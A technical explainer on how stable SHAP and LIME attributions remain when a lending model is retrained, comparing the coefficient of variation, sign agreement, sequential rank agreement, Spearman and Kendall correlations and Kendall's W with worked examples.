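# Measuring the Stability of SHAP and LIME Explanations When a Model Is Retrained

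## SHAP, LIME and the question of stability under retraining

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every input feature a number, called its attribution, for how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Attributions depend on the trained model, which in turn depends on its training data. A lender that retrains its model on a new sample can therefore get different explanations for the same applicants, even if the new model predicts just as well.

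An invented loan applicant shows how. The lender predicts the risk of default from debt-to-income ratio ($D$), income ($I$) and missed payments ($M$), and rescales each so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation 1. Fitting the same kind of linear model to two samples of past loans gives, in percentage points of risk:

$$f_A = 20 + 9D - 5I + 4M \qquad f_B = 20 + 5D - 9I + 4M$$

The applicant is one standard deviation above average in debt ratio and missed payments, and one below in income. Both models predict a 38% risk, but the main reason for refusing the loan changes from the debt ratio in model A to income in model B. In model A, the debt ratio contributes 9 points, income 5 and missed payments 4. In model B, income contributes 9 points and the debt ratio 5.

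If the true weights are 7 and −7, model A is off by $2(D+I)$ points and model B by $-2(D+I)$, so their mean squared errors are equal. The errors are small because people with high debt ratios mostly have low incomes. At a correlation of −0.85, the typical error is about 1.1 points.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use the same pair of features and say the two usually have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. They simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one model. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% had a different top reason depending on the model. The simulation deliberately included five correlated income features, so the figure is better evidence of how large the effect can get than of how common it is. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026)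 similarly reports that models with low error differed in their SHAP values for credit history, inquiries, delinquencies and credit utilization, and sometimes in the order of those features. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, call this "explanatory multiplicity".

### How SHAP and LIME compute attributions

SHAP explains the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for the applicant. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

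The calculation needs a prediction for the case where only some features are known. Most models cannot take a row with gaps, so SHAP fills the gaps from background data, usually rows from the training set. For a set $S$ of known features it keeps the applicant's values for $S$, borrows the remaining values from a background row $b$, runs the model, and averages over the rows:

$$v(S) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } f(x_S,\, b_{\text{rest}})$$

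With nothing known, $v$ is the average prediction over the background data. With everything known, it is the applicant's prediction. The attribution of feature $p$ among $P$ features is

$$\phi_p = \sum_{S \not\ni p} \frac{|S|!\,(P-|S|-1)!}{P!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{p\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when $p$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $p$. The attribution is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding $p$, taken over all orderings.

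When features interact, the contribution of each depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a model with two features predicts 20% on average, 30% when only the debt ratio is known, 26% when only missed payments are known, and 50% when both are known. The debt ratio adds 10 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 17. Missed payments add 6 or 20, which gives 13. The two attributions sum to 30, the difference between 20 and 50. Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy. For a linear model the formula reduces to $w_p(x_p - \bar{x}_p)$, the weight times the distance from the average, so the first applicant's contributions could be read directly from the equations.

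This procedure does not retrain the model, although an older relative, Shapley regression values, did so for every subset of features. With $P$ features, the calculation uses $2^{P-1}$ subsets for each feature, which is more than half a million when $P = 20$. Software that has to work for any model therefore samples subsets or orderings, and often samples the background rows too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that changing the background distribution changes the target values themselves, not just the numerical precision of the estimates.

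LIME replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one applicant, with a simple linear one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with text and images, where a perturbation removes words or greys out patches. For a table of numbers, LIME makes many altered copies $z$ of the applicant's row and runs the original model on each. It weights every copy by its closeness to the applicant, with $\pi(z) = \exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$, and then finds the coefficients $w$ that minimize

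$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_p w_p z_p\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_p w_p^2$$

The first part is an ordinary weighted regression. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients $w_p$ towards zero. These coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues used a different penalty that first picks a handful of features. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) use the ridge version in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, a retraining study of four public loan datasets.

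LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weights and penalty are heuristic choices that do not in general give Shapley values. They also found the weighting that does give Shapley values, so a regression much like LIME's can estimate SHAP.

### From attributions to rankings and tables

People mostly read explanations as ranked lists. The usual rule, which Ballegeer and colleagues follow, sorts features by the absolute value of their attributions, largest first, and so ignores the sign. An income attribution of −6 points ranks above a debt attribution of +5, although only the debt could be a reason for refusal. A feature that goes from +8 to −8 after retraining may keep its rank, which is one reason to measure values and rankings separately.

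Every metric for retraining stability is computed from the same table of attributions, which has one entry $\phi_{jip}$ for each combination of run $j$ (of $J$), test instance $i$ (of $N$) and feature $p$ (of $P$). A run consists of resampling the training data, training the model and explaining the test instances. The table below shows SHAP attributions for the invented lender, in percentage points. The second applicant's debt ratio is half a standard deviation above average, their income is half a standard deviation below, and their missed payments are three standard deviations above.

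| Run | Applicant | Debt ratio | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model A) | first | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 (model A) | second | 4.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 2 (model B) | first | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 (model B) | second | 2.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

Real tables are larger. Ballegeer and colleagues used 25 runs and 300 test applicants, so a dataset with ten features gives 75,000 attributions for each combination of model type, explanation method and class balance.

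One can compare the rows of a single applicant across runs, or average over applicants first. The second route gives global importance:

$$G_{jp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\phi_{jip}|$$

The absolute value keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling. In the small table, missed payments have the highest global importance in both runs, at 8. The importance of the debt ratio falls from 6.75 to 3.75, and that of income rises by the same amount. Someone who looked only at the top global feature would see no change, even though the first applicant's main reason has switched from debt to income.

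Because $G_{jp}$ is an average over applicants, its variance across runs is never larger than the average, over applicants, of the variance of $|\phi_{jip}|$. Caraker and colleagues conclude that individual rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones. This is true of the values, but for rankings it also requires the gaps between features to be about as wide for individuals as they are in the average. That assumption fails for the second applicant, for whom missed payments lead by at least 7.5 points, compared with 1.25 globally.

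Whether to measure the stability of global or per-instance explanations depends on how they will be used. According to *Model Interpretation and Explainability* (2024), lenders need global explanations to get a model approved internally and per-instance explanations for the "reason codes" behind a refusal. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings across 190 pairs of retrained models. Ballegeer and colleagues computed stability separately for each applicant.

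### What retraining stability is

To measure it, one fixes the learning algorithm, the explanation method and the test instances. One also fixes the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Each run then draws a new training sample from the same data. Write $\phi_{ji}$ for the list of $P$ attributions that instance $i$ gets in run $j$. The instability of instance $i$ is the expected difference between two independent runs,

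$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[d(\phi_{ji}, \phi_{j'i})\bigr]$$

for some chosen measure of difference $d$, and retraining stability is high when $\Delta_i$ is low. If $d$ is the squared difference in one feature's attribution, $\Delta_i$ is twice the variance of that attribution across runs. If $d$ counts the pairs of features that change order, $\Delta_i$ is about rankings. The expectation makes sense because, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, put it, a model trained on random data is itself a random variable.

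Some studies change only the random seed. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. For other models, a new seed may have no effect. Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from 50 XGBoost seeds once they had switched off random sampling of rows and columns. Resampling the data avoids that problem and is closer to what a lender does when it refits a model on new loans, though it leaves out any real change in the borrowers.

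Switching to another type of model is a different experiment from retraining the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the example of a defendant whom XGBoost and logistic regression both rate as high-risk, XGBoost mainly because of prior convictions and logistic regression mainly because of age.

Four other properties are easy to mistake for retraining stability.

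Repeatability is whether an explainer gives the same explanation when it is rerun on the same model. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice to explain why a model refused a loan to one applicant, "Alice". The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. LIME also varies between runs because it randomly generates altered copies of the input. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), rerunning LIME changed the feature ranking more than replacing a numerical feature with bins did. Any measurement of retraining stability therefore includes some of this variation unless the experiment controls for it.

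Robustness to the input means that a model's explanations are similar for similar people. Suppose a decision tree splits at an income of 40,000. Applicants who earn 39,900 and 40,100 can then get quite different attributions for income, and this difference will recur every time if the model never changes. Ballegeer and colleagues motivate their study with this property, citing the principle that similar inputs should get consistent explanations. However, their experiment varies the training set, so its results are about retraining.

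SHAP and LIME can also disagree with each other. For the second applicant under model A, SHAP ranks missed payments first, at 12 points, because this person is so far from the average. LIME, fitted to the same rescaled features, recovers roughly the weights 9, −5 and 4, and ranks the debt ratio first. Both are correct, because SHAP measures a contribution relative to the average applicant, while LIME measures a local slope. Two methods could disagree like this in every run and each be perfectly stable.

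Stability is also different from faithfulness, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe as matching how the model behaves near the instance. A program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable, but the applicant would learn nothing about the model from it. In the opening example, the SHAP attributions describe models A and B exactly, yet the leading feature still changes. A stable attribution can also be wrong about what causes people to default.

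### Why lenders and regulators care

When a question concerns only the model that made a decision, a lender can fairly answer it with an accurate explanation of that model. Molnar and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that variation between models matters to someone who wants to learn how a feature relates to the outcome. But applicants also act on explanations. An applicant refused by model A may spend a year lowering their debt ratio by one standard deviation, expecting their predicted risk to fall by 9 points. If the lender has switched to model B in the meantime, it falls by 5. Ballegeer and colleagues mention this confusion among customers trying to improve their credit profiles, along with legal and reputational risk for the lender. Ley and colleagues add that periodic retraining can reduce trust in the decisions.

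The regulatory case for measuring stability under retraining rests on duties to explain. Ballegeer and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" that some scholars find in the EU's data protection law, the European Banking Authority's interest in explainability, and the EU AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Caraker and colleagues object that those reasons could depend on the randomness of training. A duty to measure stability under retraining is inferred from these rules. Caraker and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the AI Act's requirement to disclose "known and foreseeable circumstances" that create risks covers unstable rankings, although the article does not mention retraining.

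## Spread of attribution values: the coefficient of variation

A natural way to measure how much an attribution changes under retraining is its standard deviation across runs. But a standard deviation of 2 percentage points is small for an attribution of 40 and large for one of 3. The coefficient of variation (CoV) therefore divides the standard deviation by the mean. Ballegeer and colleagues compute it for each feature $p$ of each test applicant $i$, then average over the $P$ features:

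$$\text{CoV}_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\sigma_{ip}}{\mu_{ip}}$$

Here $\mu_{ip}$ and $\sigma_{ip}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's importance across runs. If the importance is the same in every run, the CoV is 0. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses the same measure.

Ballegeer and colleagues print importances for five features and three runs to illustrate a ranking metric, and the same numbers work for the CoV:

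| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.447 | 0.342 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.590 | 0.282 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The average CoV is 0.37. Feature D varies more than A in absolute terms, but its CoV is half as large because D is three times as important. These standard deviations use the divisor $J-1$. Using $J$ instead would lower the average to 0.30, and the formula does not specify which divisor to use. With 25 runs, the choice of divisor changes the result by only 2%.

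### Attributions near zero

All the numbers in that table are positive. SHAP values can also be negative, so their mean can be close to zero even when their standard deviation is not, which makes the coefficient of variation very large. This happens easily with a linear model, because anyone close to the average on a feature gets a SHAP value near zero for it. The average also shifts slightly from one training sample to the next.

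Suppose the debt ratio has a weight of 9 points in every run, and an applicant's debt ratio is 0.02 standard deviations above the long-run average. In three training samples the average is −0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, which is typical variation for samples of about 600 loans. If SHAP takes its background data from the training sample, the attributions are 0.45, 0.09 and −0.27 points. Their mean is 0.09 and their standard deviation is 0.36, so the CoV is 4, more than ten times the average in the table, even though every attribution is smaller than half a point. For an applicant at 0.01, the mean is zero and the CoV is undefined. For an applicant at 0.00, the CoV is −4, and averaging it with positive values from other features could make an unstable explanation look stable. *Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021) lists mixed signs among the faults of the CoV, along with sensitivity to outliers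 and the lack of an upper bound.

Taking absolute values first prevents the CoV from exploding. The first applicant's attributions become 0.45, 0.09 and 0.27, with a CoV of 0.67. Absolute values also limit the CoV to at most $\sqrt{J}$, or 5 for 25 runs. A feature reaches this limit when its attribution is non-zero in only one run. However, absolute values hide sign changes. If income contributes +8 points in half of the runs and −8 in the rest, its CoV is 0 even though the explanation has reversed.

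Ballegeer and colleagues do not state which version of the coefficient of variation they used. They derive importances from SHAP values and LIME coefficients, and mention absolute values only when they explain how to rank features. Someone repeating the study would have to guess, and for applicants near the average, that guess could affect the result more than the choice of model.

Attributions of exactly zero cause another problem for the CoV. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoSHAP* that they are common in tree-based models, where a feature gets no attribution if it is absent from the path to a prediction. In a simulation with 1,000 retrained XGBoost models, two of the ten informative features had a total attribution of zero in 28% and 37% of runs, respectively. If a feature's attribution is zero in every run, its CoV is 0/0, and the analyst has to decide whether to count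 the feature as perfectly stable or leave it out.

### Equal weights and comparisons between studies

The average CoV gives every feature the same weight, so trivial features can dominate it. Suppose the applicant's missed payments contribute 9, 12 and 15 points in the three runs, for a CoV of 0.25. Averaging this with the debt ratio's CoV of 4 gives 2.1, almost all of it from the debt ratio, which barely affects the prediction.

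Ballegeer and colleagues compare CoVs directly across datasets, and between SHAP and LIME, on the grounds that the measure has no units. But CoVs can differ for reasons other than stability. A dataset with many minor features will tend to have a higher average CoV, even if the features that matter are equally stable. For a linear model, a feature's LIME attribution is roughly the same for every applicant, while its SHAP attribution is close to zero for applicants near the average. SHAP can therefore have a higher CoV even when both methods explain the same models without error. So the lower CoVs that Ballegeer and colleagues generally found for LIME are weak evidence that LIME is more stable.

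A higher CoV can come from a larger standard deviation or a smaller mean. Ballegeer and colleagues cut the share of defaults in the training data to 1%, which should lower predicted risks and probably shrinks attributions with them. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately would show how much of the rise in CoV comes from each.

### Probability or log-odds

The CoV also depends on the scale of the model's output. A classifier's prediction can be a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretch the ends of the probability scale. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

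The probability scale shrinks attributions by a factor that depends on the prediction. Because the prediction changes with retraining, this factor varies between runs and doesn't cancel out of the CoV as a constant factor would. Suppose a feature comes last in the order and adds 1 to the log-odds in each of two runs, from −2 to −1 in the first and from −1.5 to −0.5 in the second. The CoV is 0 in log-odds. In probability, the feature adds 15.0 and 19.5 percentage points, so the CoV is 0.19.

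Converting attributions between log-odds and probability afterwards does not solve this, because SHAP averages predictions when it computes the attributions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

The scale can affect even the sign of an attribution and which feature is most important, as Kumar and Chandran (2021) showed for logistic regression in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* For example, a model might have an intercept of 1 and two independent, normally distributed features whose contributions to the log-odds have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Someone who is average on both features gets attributions of zero in log-odds. In probability, their formula gives the first feature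 an attribution of about 7 percentage points, because knowing its value removes uncertainty about the prediction. The CoV therefore becomes very large for different people on each scale, so a study that reports it needs to name the scale.

### Other measures of spread

The next table compares some alternatives for one applicant. The debt ratio and missed payments are the same as above, and the attribution for income changes sign in one run.

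| Measure | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in three runs (points) | 0.45, 0.09, −0.27 | 9, 12, 15 | 8, −8, 8 |
| CoV, signed values | 4.00 | 0.25 | 3.46 |
| CoV, absolute values | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard deviation / total absolute attribution | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Coefficient of quartile variation | 2.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Mean pairwise change (points) | 0.48 | 4.00 | 10.67 |
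| Share of runs with the majority sign | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Both versions of the CoV rate the debt ratio as the least stable feature, and the absolute version rates income as perfectly stable. Dividing by the applicant's total absolute attribution avoids both mistakes. The standard deviation still comes from the signed values, but the denominator is the sum over all features of the mean absolute attribution, here 20.27 points:

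$$\frac{\sigma_{ip}}{\sum_q \text{mean}_j|\phi_{jiq}|}$$

Summing this over the features gives 0.62 for the whole explanation. If no attribution changes sign, the sum equals the importance-weighted average of the CoVs, because the weight $\mu_{ip}$ cancels the denominator of $\sigma_{ip}/\mu_{ip}$. For the five-feature table it is 0.40, close to the unweighted 0.37, because the least important feature there is stable. As a single unitless number, the sum is safer than the plain CoV because it fails only when every attribution is zero.

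The coefficient of quartile variation is less sensitive to outliers than the coefficient of variation. It is $(Q_3-Q_1)/(Q_3+Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the attributions fall. *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (2019) traces it to 1929. Islam, Weber and colleagues applied it to SHAP and LIME in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, but they measured variation across similar instances explained with a single model of flight delays, without retraining it.

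If an attribution is 5 points in 24 runs and 30 in one, its CoV is 0.83 and its coefficient of quartile variation is 0. Whether ignoring the odd run is an improvement depends on the purpose, since a lender puts only one trained model into use, and it could be the odd one. The coefficient of quartile variation and the robust CoV in *rquest* (2024), which is 0.75 times the distance between the quartiles, divided by the median, both still have the near-zero problem. For the debt ratio, they are 2 and 3 respectively.

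Hwang and colleagues avoid the denominator by using the mean pairwise change, which is the average absolute difference between a feature's attributions in two runs. It can be read directly as how much two retrained models typically differ, which is about 11 points on income and half a point on the debt ratio. Because it keeps the units of the prediction, a comparison between datasets needs a common scale. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution across retrained models. That gap grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed attributions, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.9 with 25, so gaps from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

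The Euclidean distance between two whole explanations is the square root of the summed squared differences over all features. In the opening example, the first applicant's attributions for debt ratio and income each changed by 4 points between models A and B, so the distance is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2} = 5.7$ points. Hwang and colleagues compare such distances with the typical distance between two random explanations, each of which divides a total of 0.4 among the features. They use the same total for every applicant, so an applicant with small attributions can stay below this reference distance even if those attributions are completely reshuffled. The distance can also be small when the top features change.

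Xiang and colleagues select features using a score that combines stability and importance. For each run, they sum a feature's absolute attributions over the explained rows. They then multiply the share of runs with a non-zero sum by $m^2/s$, where $m$ is the median of the non-zero sums and $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. The ratio $m/s$ is roughly the inverse of a CoV, and the extra factor of $m$ raises the scores of features with large attributions. This helps in choosing features, but it makes the score a poor measure of stability alone, because a feature with large, unstable attributions can score higher than one with small, stable attributions.

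### Agreement on signs

An attribution's sign shows whether a feature counts for or against an applicant, which is important enough to measure separately. The simplest measure is the share of runs in which the attribution has its more common sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) defines this share across examples explained with one model, and the same definition works across runs. If no attribution is exactly zero, the share is at least 0.5. Even random signs give an average of 0.69 with 5 runs and 0.58 with 25.

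Attributions change sign mostly in minor features. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports sign agreement for SHAP over five runs on two datasets. Agreement was 0.97 and 0.99 for the leading feature, 0.75 and 0.86 for the top five, and 0.41 and 0.58 for all features. An unweighted rate would therefore make these explanations look worse than they are for most uses. One solution is to weight each feature by its importance, as *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) does to compare explanations between years of field trials.

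Stability also depends on the type of model. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), changing the random seed flipped attribution signs in a deep network, while boosted trees trained on the same data gave nearly the same explanation each time.

### Correlation with the average explanation

Measures that treat each feature separately do not capture how features move together. Suppose that in one experiment, two runs give four features the attributions (4, 5, 6, 7) and (2, 3, 4, 5). In a second experiment, the two runs give (4, 3, 6, 5) and (2, 5, 4, 7). Each feature has the same mean and standard deviation in both experiments, so the average CoV is 0.34 in both. But the order of the features stays the same in the first experiment, while the highest-ranked feature changes in the second.

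*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) uses cases like this to criticize an earlier metric, the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance between features in the average explanation, and the noise is the variance of each feature across runs, averaged over the features. This ratio is also identical in the two experiments. The paper proposes correlating each run's explanation with the average explanation instead. The correlation is 1 for both runs of the first experiment and averages 0.73 in the second.

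Their own data are relevance scores for words, from language models that classify French news articles as information or opinion. They trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed and kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They average the explanations from 90% of the models, correlate each of the other 10% with that average, and repeat until every model has been held out, so that no explanation is compared with an average that includes it. They then transform each correlation $\rho$ to $F = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$, which makes the values closer to normally distributed. If the transformed values have mean $\bar F$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ over $m$ models, the confidence interval for the average correlation is $\tanh(\bar F \pm 2\hat\sigma/\sqrt{m})$.

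Correlation does not change when the same amount is added to every attribution or when all of them are multiplied by the same positive number. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend correlation for comparing models and settings, and add box plots of each word's scores to show the absolute changes in a single text. The method also works for SHAP and LIME, since it needs only a table of attributions. With few features, however, one large attribution can dominate the result. Attributions of (20, 3, 2, 1) and (20, 1, 2, 3) have a correlation of 0.98, although the last three features are ranked in reverse order.

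## Agreement between whole rankings: sequential rank agreement, Kendall's W and Spearman correlation

In measures that use only ranks, one large attribution cannot dominate the result, because it counts as rank 1 however far ahead it is. Sorting the five features A to E from the previous section by importance gives these ranks:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
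| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between features. In run 2, B's lead over A (0.22 to 0.21) counts as much as D's lead over C (0.65 to 0.33).

### Sequential rank agreement

In *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015) proposed sequential rank agreement (SRA) to compare any number of ranked lists, with gene rankings as their main example. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* uses SRA alongside the coefficient of variation, as do Ballegeer and colleagues.

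The calculation starts with the spread of each feature's rank. If $r_{jp}$ is the rank of feature $p$ in run $j$, and $\bar r_p$ is its mean over the $J$ runs, the variance is

$$s_p^2 = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_j (r_{jp} - \bar r_p)^2$$

Next, one chooses a depth $d$ and collects every feature that reaches the top $d$ in at least one run. This set, $S_d$, often has more than $d$ members. At depth 1 it contains both D, which leads in runs 1 and 2, and C, which leads in run 3. SRA is the square root of the average variance in the set:

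$$\text{SRA}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{p \in S_d} s_p^2}$$

Sequential rank agreement is roughly how many places on the list a feature's rank lies from its average across runs. It is 0 if all runs agree. Calculating it at each depth of the list gives a curve.

| Depth | Features in the set | Average variance | SRA | Variance expected by chance | Variance / chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
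| 1 | C, D | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 0.78 | 0.88 | 2.32 | 0.33 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 0.32 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.01 | 0.33 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.53 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

Ekstrøm and colleagues expect a typical curve to start low, because lists tend to agree on the most important items, then rise and level off. Here the lowest value comes at depth 5, because E is always last, so the top of the list looks less stable than the whole list.

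The last two columns compare each variance with the average for three randomly shuffled lists of five features. Chance variance is higher at shallow depths because a feature enters the set at depth 1 if any list ranks it first, and the other shuffled lists can put it anywhere from first to last. Relative to chance, the runs agree slightly better at depth 1 than over the whole list, so the shape of the raw curve can be misleading when there are few runs.

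### Variances, square roots and the choice of depth

Ballegeer and colleagues leave out the square root, so their SRA is the average variance. For the ranks above, their worked example gives 0.67, 0.77, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.53 at the five depths (the second value is 7/9, which rounds to 0.78). Ekstrøm and Gerds do take the root in *Compute the sequential rank agreement*, the source code of their R package SuperRanker. But the package's internal routine returns the variance when called directly, as they note in the package manual, *Sequential Rank Agreement*.

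A reader who compares two studies needs to know which version of SRA each one used. If one model's ranks scatter twice as widely as another's, its SRA is twice as high with the square root and four times as high without it. The choice can also reverse a comparison when a study averages over applicants. Suppose model X gives two applicants variances of 0 and 4, while model Y gives both of them 1.5. Model X is less stable by average variance (2 against 1.5), but model Y is less stable by average square root (1.22 against 1).

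The formula printed by Ballegeer and colleagues also divides by the size of the set twice. Taken literally, it would give 0.33 at depth 1 and 0.11 at depth 5, and datasets with more features would look more stable only because of the extra division. Their worked example divides once, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, but someone who programs the metric from that formula would get different numbers.

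Ballegeer and colleagues use a depth of 10 because they consider changes among unimportant features trivial. But one of their four datasets, Give Me Some Credit, has only ten features, so depth 10 covers the full list and the least important feature counts as much as the most important. Another has 12 features, so a feature drops out only if it ranks 11th or 12th in all 25 runs.

The set at a given depth can only grow as runs are added, because an item is included if it appears in the top $d$ of even one run. To limit this, the R package has an option to count an item only if it appears in a minimum share of the lists. It can also replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which a single odd run affects less.

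### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

The older approach compares two runs at a time and averages over all pairs of runs. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties, it depends only on the squared differences in rank:

$$\rho_{jk} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_p (r_{jp} - r_{kp})^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the order of B and C, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The sum is 10 for runs 1 and 3, which gives $\rho = 0.5$, and 4 for runs 2 and 3, which gives $\rho = 0.8$. The mean of the three correlations is 0.73.

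Kendall's correlation $\tau$ is instead the share of feature pairs that two runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five features form ten pairs. Runs 1 and 2 disagree on one of them, runs 1 and 3 on three, and runs 2 and 3 on two. The correlations are therefore 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.6. On average, two runs disagree about the order of $(1-0.6)/2 = 20\%$ of the pairs.

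Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it penalizes long moves more heavily than Kendall's does. Reversing three neighbouring features on a list of five puts three pairs out of order, and so does moving one feature by three places. Kendall's correlation is 0.4 in both cases, but Spearman's is 0.6 for the reversal and 0.4 for the long move. Kendall's is the better choice for measuring how often a statement such as "debt mattered more than income" would survive retraining.

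Caraker and colleagues try to predict how many pairs of features two independently trained models will rank in a different order. Their formula assumes that two features in the same correlated group are equally likely to appear in either order, then adds the disagreements that noise causes between groups. The prediction differed from the measured number, 36.6, by 27%.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's W summarizes all the runs at once. For each feature, one adds up its ranks over the runs. If the runs agree, these sums lie far apart, and if the runs contradict each other, the sums bunch around their mean. W divides the squared spread of the sums by the largest spread possible:

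$$W = \frac{12\,Q}{J^2(P^3-P)}, \qquad Q = \sum_p \Bigl(\sum_j r_{jp} - \frac{J(P+1)}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

In the example, the sums are 11, 9, 6, 4 and 15, and their mean is 9. This gives $Q = 4+0+9+25+36 = 74$ and $W = 888/1080 = 0.82$.

Despite its name, W is a rescaled average of Spearman's correlations, not of Kendall's. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the conversion, where $\bar\rho$ is the mean over all pairs of runs:

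$$W = \frac{(J-1)\bar\rho + 1}{J}$$

For the example, this is $(2 \times 0.733 + 1)/3 = 0.82$, as before. The formula also shows that W depends on the number of runs, $J$. If the rankings are unrelated, the mean correlation is 0 but W is $1/J$, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.04 for 25. A mean correlation of 0.5 gives a W of 0.75 with two runs and 0.52 with 25. W is therefore harder to compare between studies than the mean correlation, because two studies that find equally stable rankings can report quite different values of W if one trained more models.

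An overall average does not show whether the disagreement comes from all runs or from one. Averaging each run's correlations with the others can show this. Here the averages are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.65, so run 3 agrees least with the rest. Legendre, who used W to find species of soil mites that prefer the same sites, calculates this average for each species. In an example with four species and ten sites, three species had positive averages and one had −0.17.

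### Comparing datasets with different numbers of features

A rank can move by at most four places on a list of five and by 19 on a list of 20, so raw SRA values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. At full depth, there is an exact correction. The variance of several numbers is half the average squared difference between pairs of them. The average rank variance over all $P$ features, $V$, is therefore

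$$V = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p s_p^2 = \frac{1}{2P} \times \text{average over pairs of runs of } \sum_p (r_{jp}-r_{kp})^2$$

Spearman's formula says that the sum on the right equals $(1-\rho_{jk})\,P(P^2-1)/6$. Substituting this gives

$$V = (1-\bar\rho)\,\frac{P^2-1}{12}$$

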